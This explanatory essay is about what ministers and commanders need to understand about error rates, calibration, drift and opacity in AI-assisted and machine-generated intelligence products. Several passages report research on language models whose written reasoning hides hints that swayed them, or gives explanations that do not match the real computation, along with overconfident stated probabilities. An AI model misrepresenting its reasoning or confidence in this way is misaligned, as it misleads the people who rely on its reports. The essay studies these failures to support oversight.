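# What decision-makers understand about error and opacity in AI-generated intelligence

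## How intelligence reaches decision-makers and where AI enters

Governments keep intelligence agencies to find out things that ministers, officials and commanders cannot find out for themselves, such as what a foreign cabinet is planning, where an army has placed its missiles, or whom a terrorist group means to attack. Martin's *ai and expertise*, published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes this as decision-makers delegating their sensing, and much of their sense-making, to a service that can go where they cannot. The service gives them an intelligence product, which may be a report, an alert, a briefing, a map or a list. The decision-maker (agencies also say "consumer" or "customer") is the person who reads the product and acts on it. Software now does a growing part of both the sensing and the sense-making, so whether a minister or a commander understands how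 AI goes wrong affects decisions as large as the use of force.

*What is Intelligence?*, a public page from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, lists the customers named in US law as the President, the National Security Council, the heads of executive departments and agencies, senior military commanders and Congress. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a study commissioned by Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and its signals agency GCHQ, counts senior civil servants and the ministers who attend the National Security Council, up to the Prime Minister, as the British customers. At lower levels, police chiefs and field commanders also read intelligence, usually with less time to think about it.

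### From a question to a finished product

Agencies describe their work as a cycle. In the simplified British version that Hughes and colleagues use, it has four functions. The first is tasking, in which government sets out what it needs to know. The agencies then collect information by intercepting communications, running human sources, taking overhead photographs and reading public material. Analysts process the material by comparing it, judging how reliable it is and working out what it means. Finally, the agency or assessment body disseminates the finished product. The CIA's *The intelligence cycle* splits the third function in two, with "processing" (such as translating and transcribing) before "analysis and production". In practice the work is less orderly, and the stages often run at the same time.

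Some intelligence products, such as one agency's reading of a satellite picture, draw on a single type of collection. Others are written by all-source analysts, who combine every available kind of material into one judgement. A minister deciding on sanctions or a troop deployment will mostly see all-source work, which is several steps removed from the raw material.

Hughes and colleagues expect AI to enter at the collection or processing stage. In either case, they say, all-source analysts should put the AI's contribution in context and tell the decision-maker about its limits. That works as long as an analyst handles the intelligence before it reaches the decision-maker and knows that AI was involved.

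### AI-assisted and machine-generated products

An AI-assisted product is one that an analyst is responsible for but in which AI did part of the work. For example, an analyst might write a paper for a foreign minister on whether a neighbouring army intends to mobilise, using intercepted messages that AI software has translated from a language the analyst cannot read. The analyst would weigh the translations alongside a diplomat's cable and an agent's report before reaching a judgement. If the software had translated the word for "exercise" as "operation", that judgement would rest partly on a mistake that the minister had no way of seeing.

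The CIA uses AI to triage, translate and transcribe material for its analysts, according to the Aspen Institute (2024). Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, has promised AI "coworkers" inside its analytic software and said that they will not do the analysts' thinking. But The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms* includes drafting assessments and verifying findings among the planned tasks. "AI-assisted" can therefore describe anything from a report with one translated paragraph to a whole text that a model drafted and an analyst edited. Readers can tell from the term who is responsible for the product, but little about how much of it AI produced.

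A machine-generated product is one that a system makes and sends without a human analyst writing or checking it. For example, software could label six shapes in a satellite image of an airfield as bombers and send the coordinates and time to a commander's screen without anyone looking at the image. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), the US agency for maps and imagery, has the components for this. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes software that detects and identifies objects in imagery and video, sends tip-offs and alerts, and feeds its detections into other military systems. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* on NGA and Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) suggest that fully machine-made products already circulate at senior levels.

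### Classifiers and language models

Most of these products rely on one of two kinds of system. One is a classifier, which sorts things into categories that its makers fixed in advance, or detects one kind of thing among many others. In imagery work, people first label a large number of pictures with what each contains, such as a bomber, a fuel truck or nothing of interest. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then director of NGA, told Defense One (2024) that this labelling is the essence of machine learning for computer vision. During training, the software adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until its answers match the human labels as often as possible. It then uses those numbers to calculate a score for each category from the pixels of a new picture, say 0.87 for "bomber". If a score is above a threshold that somebody chose, the system raises an alert. Unless someone has built in a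 category for unfamiliar objects, a plywood decoy gets whatever score its outline produces. Because the 0.87 comes from arithmetic on pixels, only testing can show whether 87 in 100 such detections are really bombers.

Developers train a language model on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and then train it further to give answers that people or automatic graders rate as good. When a user types a question, the model calculates a probability for every word fragment that could follow. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation hundreds or thousands of times until the answer is complete. Developers often connect the model to a search tool or a document store so that it can use and cite sources, but it still writes by predicting one fragment at a time. A false statement can therefore have the same grammar and assured tone as a true one, and sometimes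 comes with a reference to a document that does not exist.

A hallucination is a false statement that a language model produces in the same form as a true one. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024), written by a US government analyst on a fellowship at Harvard, warns that such output can look convincing yet contain errors or be entirely fraudulent. An image classifier can mislabel or miss an object, which anyone with the picture can check, whereas a language model can get wrong anything that a sentence can express, including the source, the date and the link between two facts.

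A second difficulty with both kinds of system is opacity, which means that the reader, and often the analyst or developer too, cannot see how a system reached its output. Hughes and colleagues use "black box" for a system whose calculations are invisible to the user. The causes differ for each person. The minister cannot see the workings because the intelligence product leaves them out. The analyst may have bought or inherited the tool, or may be using the output of one model that took its input from another. The developer can print out every number inside the model and still not find the kind of reason a person would give.

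### How analysts state uncertainty

Long before AI, agencies developed a vocabulary to tell readers how far to trust a judgement. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) sets out the British vocabulary, which has two parts. One part is the probability yardstick, an official table that ties words such as "likely" to ranges of probability. Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure like 55% would look more exact than it is. The American equivalent is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets the rules for analytic products across the US agencies. Its current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015, since amended), offers two interchangeable sets of terms and strongly discourages analysts from mixing them.

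| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40 to under 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
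| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95 to under 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The two scales do not match exactly. An American "unlikely" can mean 44%, which a British paper would call a "realistic possibility". The British scale also leaves gaps between its bands, while the American bands touch. Experimenters have tested how readers interpret these words. Writers do not always follow the official definitions. A former analyst who has written and edited thousands of assessments recalls in The Cipher Brief that only a tiny percentage used the ICD 203 framework. This is one person's recollection, offered in an argument for a simpler scale, but if it is even roughly right, readers cannot assume that the writer of an American product used "likely" to mean 55–80%.

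The other part of the British system is the analytic confidence rating, which is high, moderate or low. It measures how well founded a judgement is, separately from how probable the event is. Analysts set the rating by assessing three things: the information base (what sources there are and how good they are), analytical rigour (how thoroughly they have examined the material), and complexity and volatility (how complicated the subject is and how fast it is changing). A short statement accompanies the rating and explains where the remaining doubt comes from and, where possible, what would reduce it.

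Suppose an analyst writes, "It is likely that the brigade will cross the border within thirty days." On the British yardstick, "likely" means a probability of roughly 55–75%. If the judgement rests on intercepted orders, fresh imagery and two human sources who do not know each other, the analyst might rate confidence high. If it rests on a single report from a new source and a memory of what the same army did ten years ago, the analyst might still write the same sentence, but confidence would be low. A decision-maker should treat the two cases differently, because in the second a single new report could turn "likely" into "unlikely". High confidence also does not mean high probability. Someone who has examined a fair coin can be highly confident that the chance of heads is one half. American analysts may not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, because readers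 confuse them.

The probability scale is only one part of ICD 203. The directive also contains nine tradecraft standards, under which an analytic product must:

1. describe the quality and credibility of its sources, data and methodologies;
2. express and explain the uncertainty in its main judgements;
3. distinguish the underlying intelligence from the analyst's assumptions and judgements;
4. consider alternative explanations;
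5. be relevant to the customer and address implications;
6. argue clearly and logically;
7. explain how its judgements have changed, or stayed the same, since earlier products;
8. make accurate judgements;
9. use visual material where that helps.

Under the eighth standard, accuracy includes whether the reader receives the message the analyst meant to send, but the writer is responsible for meeting it. The amended directive requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year and sets no requirements for the people who read the products.

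### Why the rules exist

Much of this apparatus goes back to the intelligence failure over Iraq. In September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons, based on the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the senior body that issues British assessments. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the dossier did not make the JIC's warnings about the limits of the intelligence clear enough, which it called a serious weakness. It also found that publishing the dossier in the JIC's name had put more weight on the intelligence than it could bear. The government responded in *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005). It created a professional head of intelligence analysis, whose successors maintain the yardstick, and added a box to JIC papers describing the extent and depth of the evidence. It also circulated a confidential guide reminding readers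 of the limitations of intelligence, one of the few measures aimed at decision-makers.

The Iraq Inquiry, chaired by Sir John Chilcot, reported in 2016 and found fault with both the producers and the users of intelligence. Tony Blair's foreword to the dossier had said the intelligence established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. The Inquiry concluded that it had not, and that people had failed to recognise how far the judgements of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) depended on inference from Iraq's past behaviour. Neither the JIC nor policy-makers ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons. After September 2002, nobody asked the JIC to review its judgements on Iraq's capabilities, and it did not offer to. The Inquiry's lessons included the need to describe accurately how robust the evidence is, to state explicitly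 how likely events are, and to keep facts separate from opinion and belief.

The United States had a similar failure in 2002, when it produced a faulty national estimate. McMahon recounts that Congress responded with a reform act in 2004, which led to the ICD 203 standards that took effect in 2007.

### Rules written for human judgement

In all of this, the concern was that a human judgement might mislead a minister, and the remedy was to make the analyst spell out its basis. ICD 203 refers throughout to analysts' assumptions, reasoning and confidence, and McMahon points out that it does not explicitly address technology. The word "methodologies" in the first standard could be read to cover an AI tool, but an analyst may not know, and so cannot disclose, that a model filtered or translated the material several steps earlier. Other American rules do address AI. A sourcing standard for open-source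 material mentions it, as MeriTalk reported, and ODNI has a separate directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*. On analytic bias, however, that directive refers agencies back to ICD 203.

The old rules still apply to the analyst who writes an AI-assisted paper, even if that analyst cannot see how the tool works. The airfield alert is a harder case. It arrives with a score of 0.87, the kind of precise-looking figure that the British yardstick is meant to keep away from readers. No analyst has assessed the information base or considered whether the bombers might be plywood decoys, and none is available to explain the score, so the commander has to make that judgement alone.

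## Theory: what a reader must know about error rates and opacity

A commander who receives the airfield alert cannot look inside the software. But simple arithmetic shows why a score of 0.87 or a supplier's figure of "98% accurate" is not enough to judge whether the alert is right, and what else the commander needs to find out.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Suppose a system scans pictures of 10,000 military vehicles, of which 20 are missile launchers. It detects 95% of the launchers and raises a false alarm on 2% of the other vehicles.

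| | Launcher | Other vehicle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 19 | about 200 | about 219 |
| No alert | 1 | about 9,780 | about 9,781 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

The system has sorted about 9,800 of the 10,000 vehicles correctly, so the supplier can truthfully call it 98% accurate. But only 19 of its roughly 219 alerts are correct, so a commander who strikes on the basis of one alert alone has about a 9% chance of hitting a launcher. Accuracy is a poor guide here because almost none of the vehicles are launchers, and software that never raised an alert would be 99.8% accurate.

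Two other measures are more useful. Recall is the share of real cases that a system finds, here 19 out of 20, or 95%. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct, here 19 out of about 219, or 9%. Decision-makers need to know the precision to judge whether an alert is likely to be correct, and the recall to judge whether the absence of an alert means that there are no launchers.

The system is still useful despite its low precision. A vehicle picked at random has a 0.2% chance of being a launcher, and an alert raises that chance more than fortyfold. An analyst can also check 219 alerts in a day, but not 10,000 pictures. The alerts become dangerous when they go straight to a reader who treats each one as a finding.

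The precision is low because the base rate is low, meaning that the thing sought is rare among all the cases examined. If the same system scanned a missile depot where 2,000 of 10,000 vehicles were launchers, it would find 1,900 of them and raise 160 false alarms, for a precision of 92%. Any statement of a system's precision must therefore specify where the system is used.

A score such as 0.87 has the same weakness. Suppose the developers tested the system on pictures, half of which showed launchers, and 87% of the detections that scored 0.87 were correct. In that test, launchers received the score nearly seven times as often as other vehicles did (0.87 ÷ 0.13). But among the 10,000 vehicles there are 499 others for every launcher. Even if the vehicles look as they did in the test, a detection with a score of 0.87 will be right only about once in 76 times.

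Moving the alert threshold trades precision against recall, as in these invented results for the same 10,000 vehicles:

| Alert threshold | Launchers found | False alarms | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 998 | 100% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 200 | 95% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 14 | 10 | 70% | 58% |

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. A city's air-defence warning might justify the lowest threshold, while a strike list would need the highest and human checks as well. Choosing the threshold is a decision about risk, and a developer may have made it without knowing what the alerts would be used for. Hughes and colleagues think analysts should expect to see precision and recall at different thresholds. A commander who sees only the alerts cannot tell where the threshold is set.

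### Errors that add up

Even a very reliable system may well make a mistake in a long product. If a paper contains 40 factual statements and each independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99 to the power of 40, or about 67%. That leaves about a one-in-three chance of at least one error.

Errors also accumulate when programs work in a chain. One program might transcribe an intercepted call, and others translate it, pick out the names, match them to a database and summarise the result. If each of the five steps is right 95% of the time, and any mistake spoils the outcome, the result is right 77% of the time (0.95 to the fifth power). An error at the start of the chain carries through to the end, whereas a single error in the 40-statement paper may leave the other 39 statements unaffected.

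Both calculations assume that errors are independent, so that one mistake doesn't change the chance of another. This is often false. If all 40 statements rest on one translated message, they may all be right or all be wrong together. In that extreme case, the share of papers with any error falls to 1%, but every statement in those papers is wrong. At the other extreme, where no paper has more than one error, 40% of papers contain an error. The average is 0.4 errors per paper in every case. For the five-step chain, the chance of a correct result is between 75% and 95%, depending on how the errors overlap.

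Later steps can also correct earlier mistakes or make them worse. Hughes and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a biased model influences what an agency collects next, so the new data have the same bias and the model then gives its predictions higher confidence scores. No reader can work out these effects from a finished paper. But most judgements rest on three or four of the 40 statements, and a decision-maker can ask which ones and whether anybody has checked them against the original material.

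### Two reports from one source

Agreement between sources is one of the main reasons to believe an intelligence report, and AI makes it easy to produce agreement that has no value as evidence. Suppose analysts put the chance that a neighbouring army is mobilising at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. A report then arrives that is ten times as likely to appear if the army is mobilising as if it is not. Multiplying the odds by ten, which statisticians call the likelihood ratio, gives 10 to 19, a probability of 34%. A second report of equal strength, from an independent source, raises the odds to 100 to 19, or 84%. A minister might order more intelligence collection at 34% and call an emergency meeting at 84%.

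Suppose the two reports are summaries of the same intercepted message, written by the same model. If the message was a deception, or the model misread a word in it, both summaries will probably be wrong in the same way. The second summary has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so the probability stays at about 34%. But a paper that cites both will look to its reader as if it cited two independent reports, which would raise the probability to 84%.

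Using a different company's model for the second summary helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two answers was better and measured how far their errors coincided. They convert the result into an effective number of independent judges:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Ten judges, made from five small models with two sets of instructions each, had an error correlation of 0.21 and carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were far more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together they carried as much information as about 1.4 independent judges, and they made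 the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula measures lost information and does not predict how often a majority vote will be right. The three leading models' majority vote was still right 93% of the time, though this was hardly better than one of them alone.

Other tests also found that models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on one set of questions and 60% on another. This happened more often with more accurate models. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough numerical estimates. Running one model repeatedly averaged out its random scatter, but different models tended to err in the same direction on the same question. Pooling 15 models left that shared error about as large as before,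 whereas independent errors would have shrunk almost fourfold. None of these tests used intelligence material, so the exact correlations may not carry over, but there is little reason to expect models' errors to become independent when they read intercepts.

### Calibration

A system that attaches probabilities to its statements is calibrated if those probabilities match how often the statements prove right. Of all the statements it marks "90%", about nine in ten should be true. The Brier score, a common measure for probability forecasts, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better.

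| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade crosses the border | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Government falls | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Port reopens | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| Missile test takes place | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The squared errors add up to 0.95, so the score is 0.24. Someone who knew nothing and answered 0.5 every time would score 0.25. One confident mistake, about the government, accounts for most of the total. If the system had assigned 0.6 there, its score would have been 0.125.

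Forecasters also get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Someone who believes that an event is 70% likely can expect a score of 0.21 from saying 0.7, and 0.27, which is worse, from exaggerating to 0.95. ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose the score for that reason in *ConfidenceBench*, which tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Guessing at random among four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. A human volunteer with internet access got only 70.5% of the answers right but scored 0.105, almost level with a model that got 82.7% right and scored 0.103, because the volunteer had a better idea of which answers to doubt.

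Language models' stated confidence tends to exceed their accuracy on hard questions. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models from 2024 and 2025 were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. The gap was largest on difficult tasks, and the models were underconfident on easy ones, a pattern also seen in people. When the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their stated confidence was 34% and their accuracy was about 10%. Models that reason at length before answering did much better on the lifespan questions overall, with average confidence within a percentage point of their accuracy.

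That improvement has not eliminated overconfidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), a much newer model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, picked 100 open mathematical conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle. Its average estimate was 62%, and it settled 10%. The design makes the gap look worse, because choosing problems by their estimated chances tends to select those whose chances the model has overestimated. But intelligence systems select in the same way when they pass on only their most confident findings. Ministers also tend to ask about things that are hard to know, so a calibration figure averaged over easy and hard questions will overstate how well calibrated the system is on their questions.

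Good calibration is not enough to show a reader which warnings to act on. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a system that always states its own average accuracy is perfectly calibrated. If 70 of 100 warnings come true and all 100 are labelled "70%", the labels are correct but do not help the reader choose between the warnings. The probabilities also have to be higher for the warnings that come true than for those that do not.

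### Drift

All these figures come from tests, so they describe performance under test conditions. Drift is a system's loss of accuracy as real conditions come to differ from its training data. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which 91% of machine-learning models degraded over time.

If the launcher detector learned from summer pictures of a desert and a commander uses it over snow-covered forest, its recall might fall to 60% and its false alarms rise to 5%. It would then find 12 of the 20 launchers but raise about 511 alerts, a precision of just over 2%. The screen would look the same and show the same kinds of score, so nobody would notice the decline without checking a sample of alerts and a sample of unflagged vehicles against other evidence. An enemy who learns what the software looks for can cause the same decline on purpose with netting or plywood.

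Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a review for the US Department of Energy, count extrapolation beyond the training context among the causes of uncertainty in AI. They separate randomness that no further data would remove from uncertainty caused by a gap in the model's knowledge. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to wait for more data. A detector trained without pictures of snow can improve with training on some, but if a general has not yet decided whether to attack, more pictures of the army may not reduce the doubt.

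### What a summary leaves out

A summary can pass every check described so far and still mislead, because those checks only detect false statements. Suppose that 59 of 60 intercepted messages deal with fuel, rations and leave during an exercise, and the other orders a field hospital to stock blood. A model writes that the messages "describe preparations for an exercise, including fuel, rations and leave". That is true, but it leaves out the one message that might point to a real war.

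This is a failure of recall, and it is harder to notice than a failure of precision because the reader has nothing to check. Hughes and colleagues see the same risk when AI sorts material before an analyst reads it. Software tuned to familiar patterns may keep searching the same kind of material and never look at the rest. An agency can estimate the loss by having people read a random sample of what the software discarded. If a filter has discarded a million messages and a random thousand of them include two that mattered, it has probably discarded around 2,000 that mattered, with a wide margin of error.

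Dreslin and Baweja open their review with a case from 1988. Officers on the American warship USS Vincennes reported that an approaching aircraft was descending to attack them, while its transponder indicated a commercial flight. The crew shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had both signals, but an AI-generated summary that included the officers' report and omitted the transponder reading would leave a captain unaware that the evidence conflicted.

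### Three sources of opacity

Readers could tolerate most of these errors if they could see how a system reached its output. Three things prevent that, and each calls for a different response.

One cause of opacity is secrecy. An agency may classify a model's sources and design, and a company may withhold its training data and its model's internal workings. ffrench-Constant and colleagues note that people who use a commercial model over the internet often cannot get the probabilities it calculates for each fragment of text, so they have to ask it to state its confidence in words or numbers. The agency or company that chose secrecy can reverse that choice. An inspector with the right clearance and contract can examine the training data, test results and record of changes, even if the minister never does.

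Opacity also comes from complexity, which a security clearance does not overcome. Anthropic wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that its developers did not understand how their models did most of what they did. Its researchers had built tools to follow the computation inside one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the tools captured only a fraction of it, and a person needed a few hours to make sense of the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. An intelligence paper may draw on thousands of pages. Agencies can sometimes avoid the problem by using a simpler method, and Hughes and colleagues advise against a black-box model where an explainable one would answer the question fully.

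The remaining source of opacity is the model's own explanations. A language model will readily explain its answer, but the explanation may not match the computation that produced it. When Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude added 36 and 59, they found that one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. Asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school, because it had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it.

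### Whether a model's stated reasoning can be trusted

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what drove the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agency might hope to use this reasoning as it would an analyst's working notes. Research from 2025 and 2026 partly supports that hope.

One way to test faithfulness is to plant a hint and see whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, first plain and then with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured it. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and by Young's main measure their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of them, with a range of 40% to 90% across models. The rate was only 54% when the hint was an expert's opinion, and 36%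 when the hint was that the model had given that answer before. These two kinds of hint are the most worrying for intelligence work, because an analyst may well type in the office's existing view before asking a question.

A rougher count, based on keywords, found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression. A simpler explanation is that nobody asked the models to list their influences, and short answers leave things out. Either way, the finished product a minister reads will normally contain the answer but not the reasoning.

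Because planted hints are artificial, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) instead asked models pairs of questions that must have opposite answers in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. One model, asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, said no, because India is in the northern hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it usually said no again, because "south of" has no real meaning between continents. Each answer is plausible to someone who sees only that one. Across 4,834 pairs, the rate of this kind of inconsistency ranged from almost zero to 13% depending on the model, and models that reason at length had the lowest rates. The wording of a question might also change which facts a model recalls, which would explain some of the cases without after-the-fact justification.

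Even honest reasoning can be hard to interpret. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted a model many times from each step of its written reasoning to see which steps changed the result. In one geometry problem, two almost identical steps raised the possibility of a mistake, but one had no effect while the other increased the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that models often settle on an answer early and keep writing as if they had not. This happened mostly on easy questions, while on difficult ones the written reasoning followed real changes inside the model, which is encouraging for intelligence work.

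The best evidence in favour of explanations is *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a similar case. For example, if an observer predicts correctly 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation has removed 30% of the errors. Across 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of the errors. But 5–15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five observers, themselves AI models, predicted wrongly. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose to stay on course, on the principle that one should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

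In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), human participants also predicted a model's answers better when they had its explanations, and they became more confident. That added confidence is a problem if misleading explanations raise it as well as good ones. Readers also can't assume that a larger model's explanations are more faithful. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at naming a change that would reverse their answer, but Young found no strong link between size and faithfulness, and Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among commercial models.

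Readers can reasonably treat a model's explanation as a lead to follow up. If a model attributes a warning to a particular intercept, someone can remove that intercept and run the model again. If the warning stays the same, the intercept was not needed for it, and the explanation is at best incomplete.

### Analysts are opaque too

A defender of these systems can reply that human analysts' reasoning is opaque too. Anthropic makes a version of this point, noting that even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how brains work. Analysts give tidy reasons for judgements they reached by habit, and the failure over Iraq showed that people throughout an assessment system had not recognised how much they relied on inference. Analysts who trained together and read the same files can also share a blind spot, just as models can.

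These points are true, and they show that a system need not be fully transparent before anyone uses it. They do not show that a model deserves the same trust as an analyst, because the two can be checked in different ways.

A minister can ask an analyst what would change her mind and hold her to the answer a month later. The analyst can go back to the officer who runs the source, notice that a question rests on a false premise, or admit that she doesn't know enough to answer. She has a record under her own name, and her career suffers if she hides a doubt that mattered. A model will answer the same questions, but it faces no such penalty, and research on faithfulness shows that its account of its own reasons needs separate testing. By the following month, the supplier may also have replaced it with a version that behaves differently.

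Researchers can test a model in ways they can't test an analyst, because an analyst would remember the file. Arcuschin and colleagues put each question to each model ten times, with no memory of the earlier attempts. An agency can run a system on thousands of old cases with known outcomes, or change one fact and keep everything else the same. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) used tests of this kind on hiring, lending and university admissions, and found factors that swayed a model's decisions but never appeared in its reasoning. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the same input can produce different answers and explanations on different runs, and that removing a comma can change the output. A tester therefore needs many runs to draw a reliable conclusion.

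So the comparison with analysts supports the case for a system only if someone has run the tests. An untested model that sends alerts straight to a commander has neither an analyst's accountability nor the test results that could substitute for it.

### Questions for the reader to ask

A decision-maker does not have to do any of the sums, but should be able to put these questions to whoever supplies the product:

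1. How rare is the thing this system looks for, and how many of its alerts have been right in conditions like these?
2. How many real cases does it miss, and who chose the threshold?
3. Which few statements does the judgement depend on, and has a person compared them with the original material?
4. Do the reports that agree come from separate sources, or from one source or one model twice?
5. When the system says "80%" on questions as hard as this one, how often is it right?
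6. When and where did someone last test it, and what has changed since?
7. What did the software leave out, and has anyone read a sample of it?
8. Does the answer change if we remove the evidence that is supposed to support it?
9. Who will answer for this product if it is wrong?

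## Performance tests: the error rates on record

Decision-makers need error rates, but few are public for the imagery systems that agencies run themselves. Many have been published for commercial language models, though the tests use ordinary public material and the headline figures are easy to misread.

### Image detection

Maven, the US military's flagship AI programme, finds and labels objects in satellite pictures and video. The Pentagon set it up in 2017, and NGA took over the imagery work in January 2023. The best-known public figures on its accuracy come from Bloomberg, which reported in 2024 that soldiers identified objects correctly about 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, and that Maven did worse in snow. Those figures are more than two years old and describe models that NGA has probably replaced.

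Even when the figures were new, a commander would also have needed the false-alarm rate. If the 60% figure was Maven's recall, the system would find 12 of the 20 launchers among the 10,000 vehicles. If it also flagged 2% of the other vehicles, about 6% of its alerts would be correct. If it flagged only 0.1% of them, about 55% of its alerts would be correct.

The comparison with soldiers also overstates the software's disadvantage, because soldiers cannot look at everything. A soldier with time to examine 1,000 of the 10,000 vehicles would come across about two launchers and recognise one or two of them, while the software, examining all of them, would find 12.

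NGA now says that one of Maven's achievements is improving its models to "meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". It gives no test results and doesn't specify the objects, the weather, the false-alarm rate or the people the models were compared with, who could have been anyone from soldiers to veteran imagery analysts. If the standard was the 84% that Bloomberg reported for soldiers, a model that met it would still get about one object in six wrong.

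Whitworth, then NGA's director, told the Defense Writers Group (2024) that the numbers of models and daily detections were rising fast, but he declined to give figures: "I don't think we need to show those metrics." He did say that computer vision and better record-keeping had cut the work on one regular product about the war in Gaza from about 600 staff hours to about 200.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because an enemy could use a published table of miss rates by weather and terrain to decide when and where to move its launchers. But that is no reason to keep the table from a commander with the right clearance who is about to act on an alert.

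### NGA's accreditation pilot

At the same meeting, in August 2024, Whitworth announced a pilot scheme called Accreditation of GEOINT AI Models (AGAIM), under which NGA would formally approve models for use after an evaluation. GEOINT is intelligence from imagery and maps. According to the prepared definition he read out, the pilot evaluates "the methodology and robustness of a program's model development and test procedures". The evaluators examine how a team builds and tests its model, rather than giving every model the same test and ranking the results.

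Whitworth said he wanted everyone to meet the same standards for accuracy, precision and telling combatants from non-combatants. GovCIO's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development* adds location errors to that list. The pilot covers computer vision, so it would not apply to a language model that drafts a paper. Whitworth would not say whether NGA might require companies to adopt the scheme, but he expected any detection used on a GEOINT system at the agency's own levels of certainty to come from an accredited model.

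SpaceNews reported that the pilot was still at an early stage, with many details undecided. Whitworth announced no pass mark, no set of test images and no plan to publish the scores of approved models. A commander would therefore know that somebody had inspected an accredited model's development and testing, but two accredited models could miss very different numbers of launchers. The commander would still have to ask what use the approval covers and what the test results were.

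Whitworth expected that people would still be needed after accreditation. He warned that clever adversaries would confound both the training data and the models, and said he trusted analysts with 10 to 40 years' experience to notice this and have the model recalibrated. A machine-generated product reaches its reader without being checked by such analysts.

### A 59% "hallucination rate"

Language models are easier for outsiders to test, because anyone can buy access to them. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares commercial models, runs a test of what models do when they can't answer a question correctly. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test, which has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and engineering. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero (Artificial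 Analysis, 2025). The firm has published a tenth of the original questions. Models do about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, so they have probably not just memorised the published answers.

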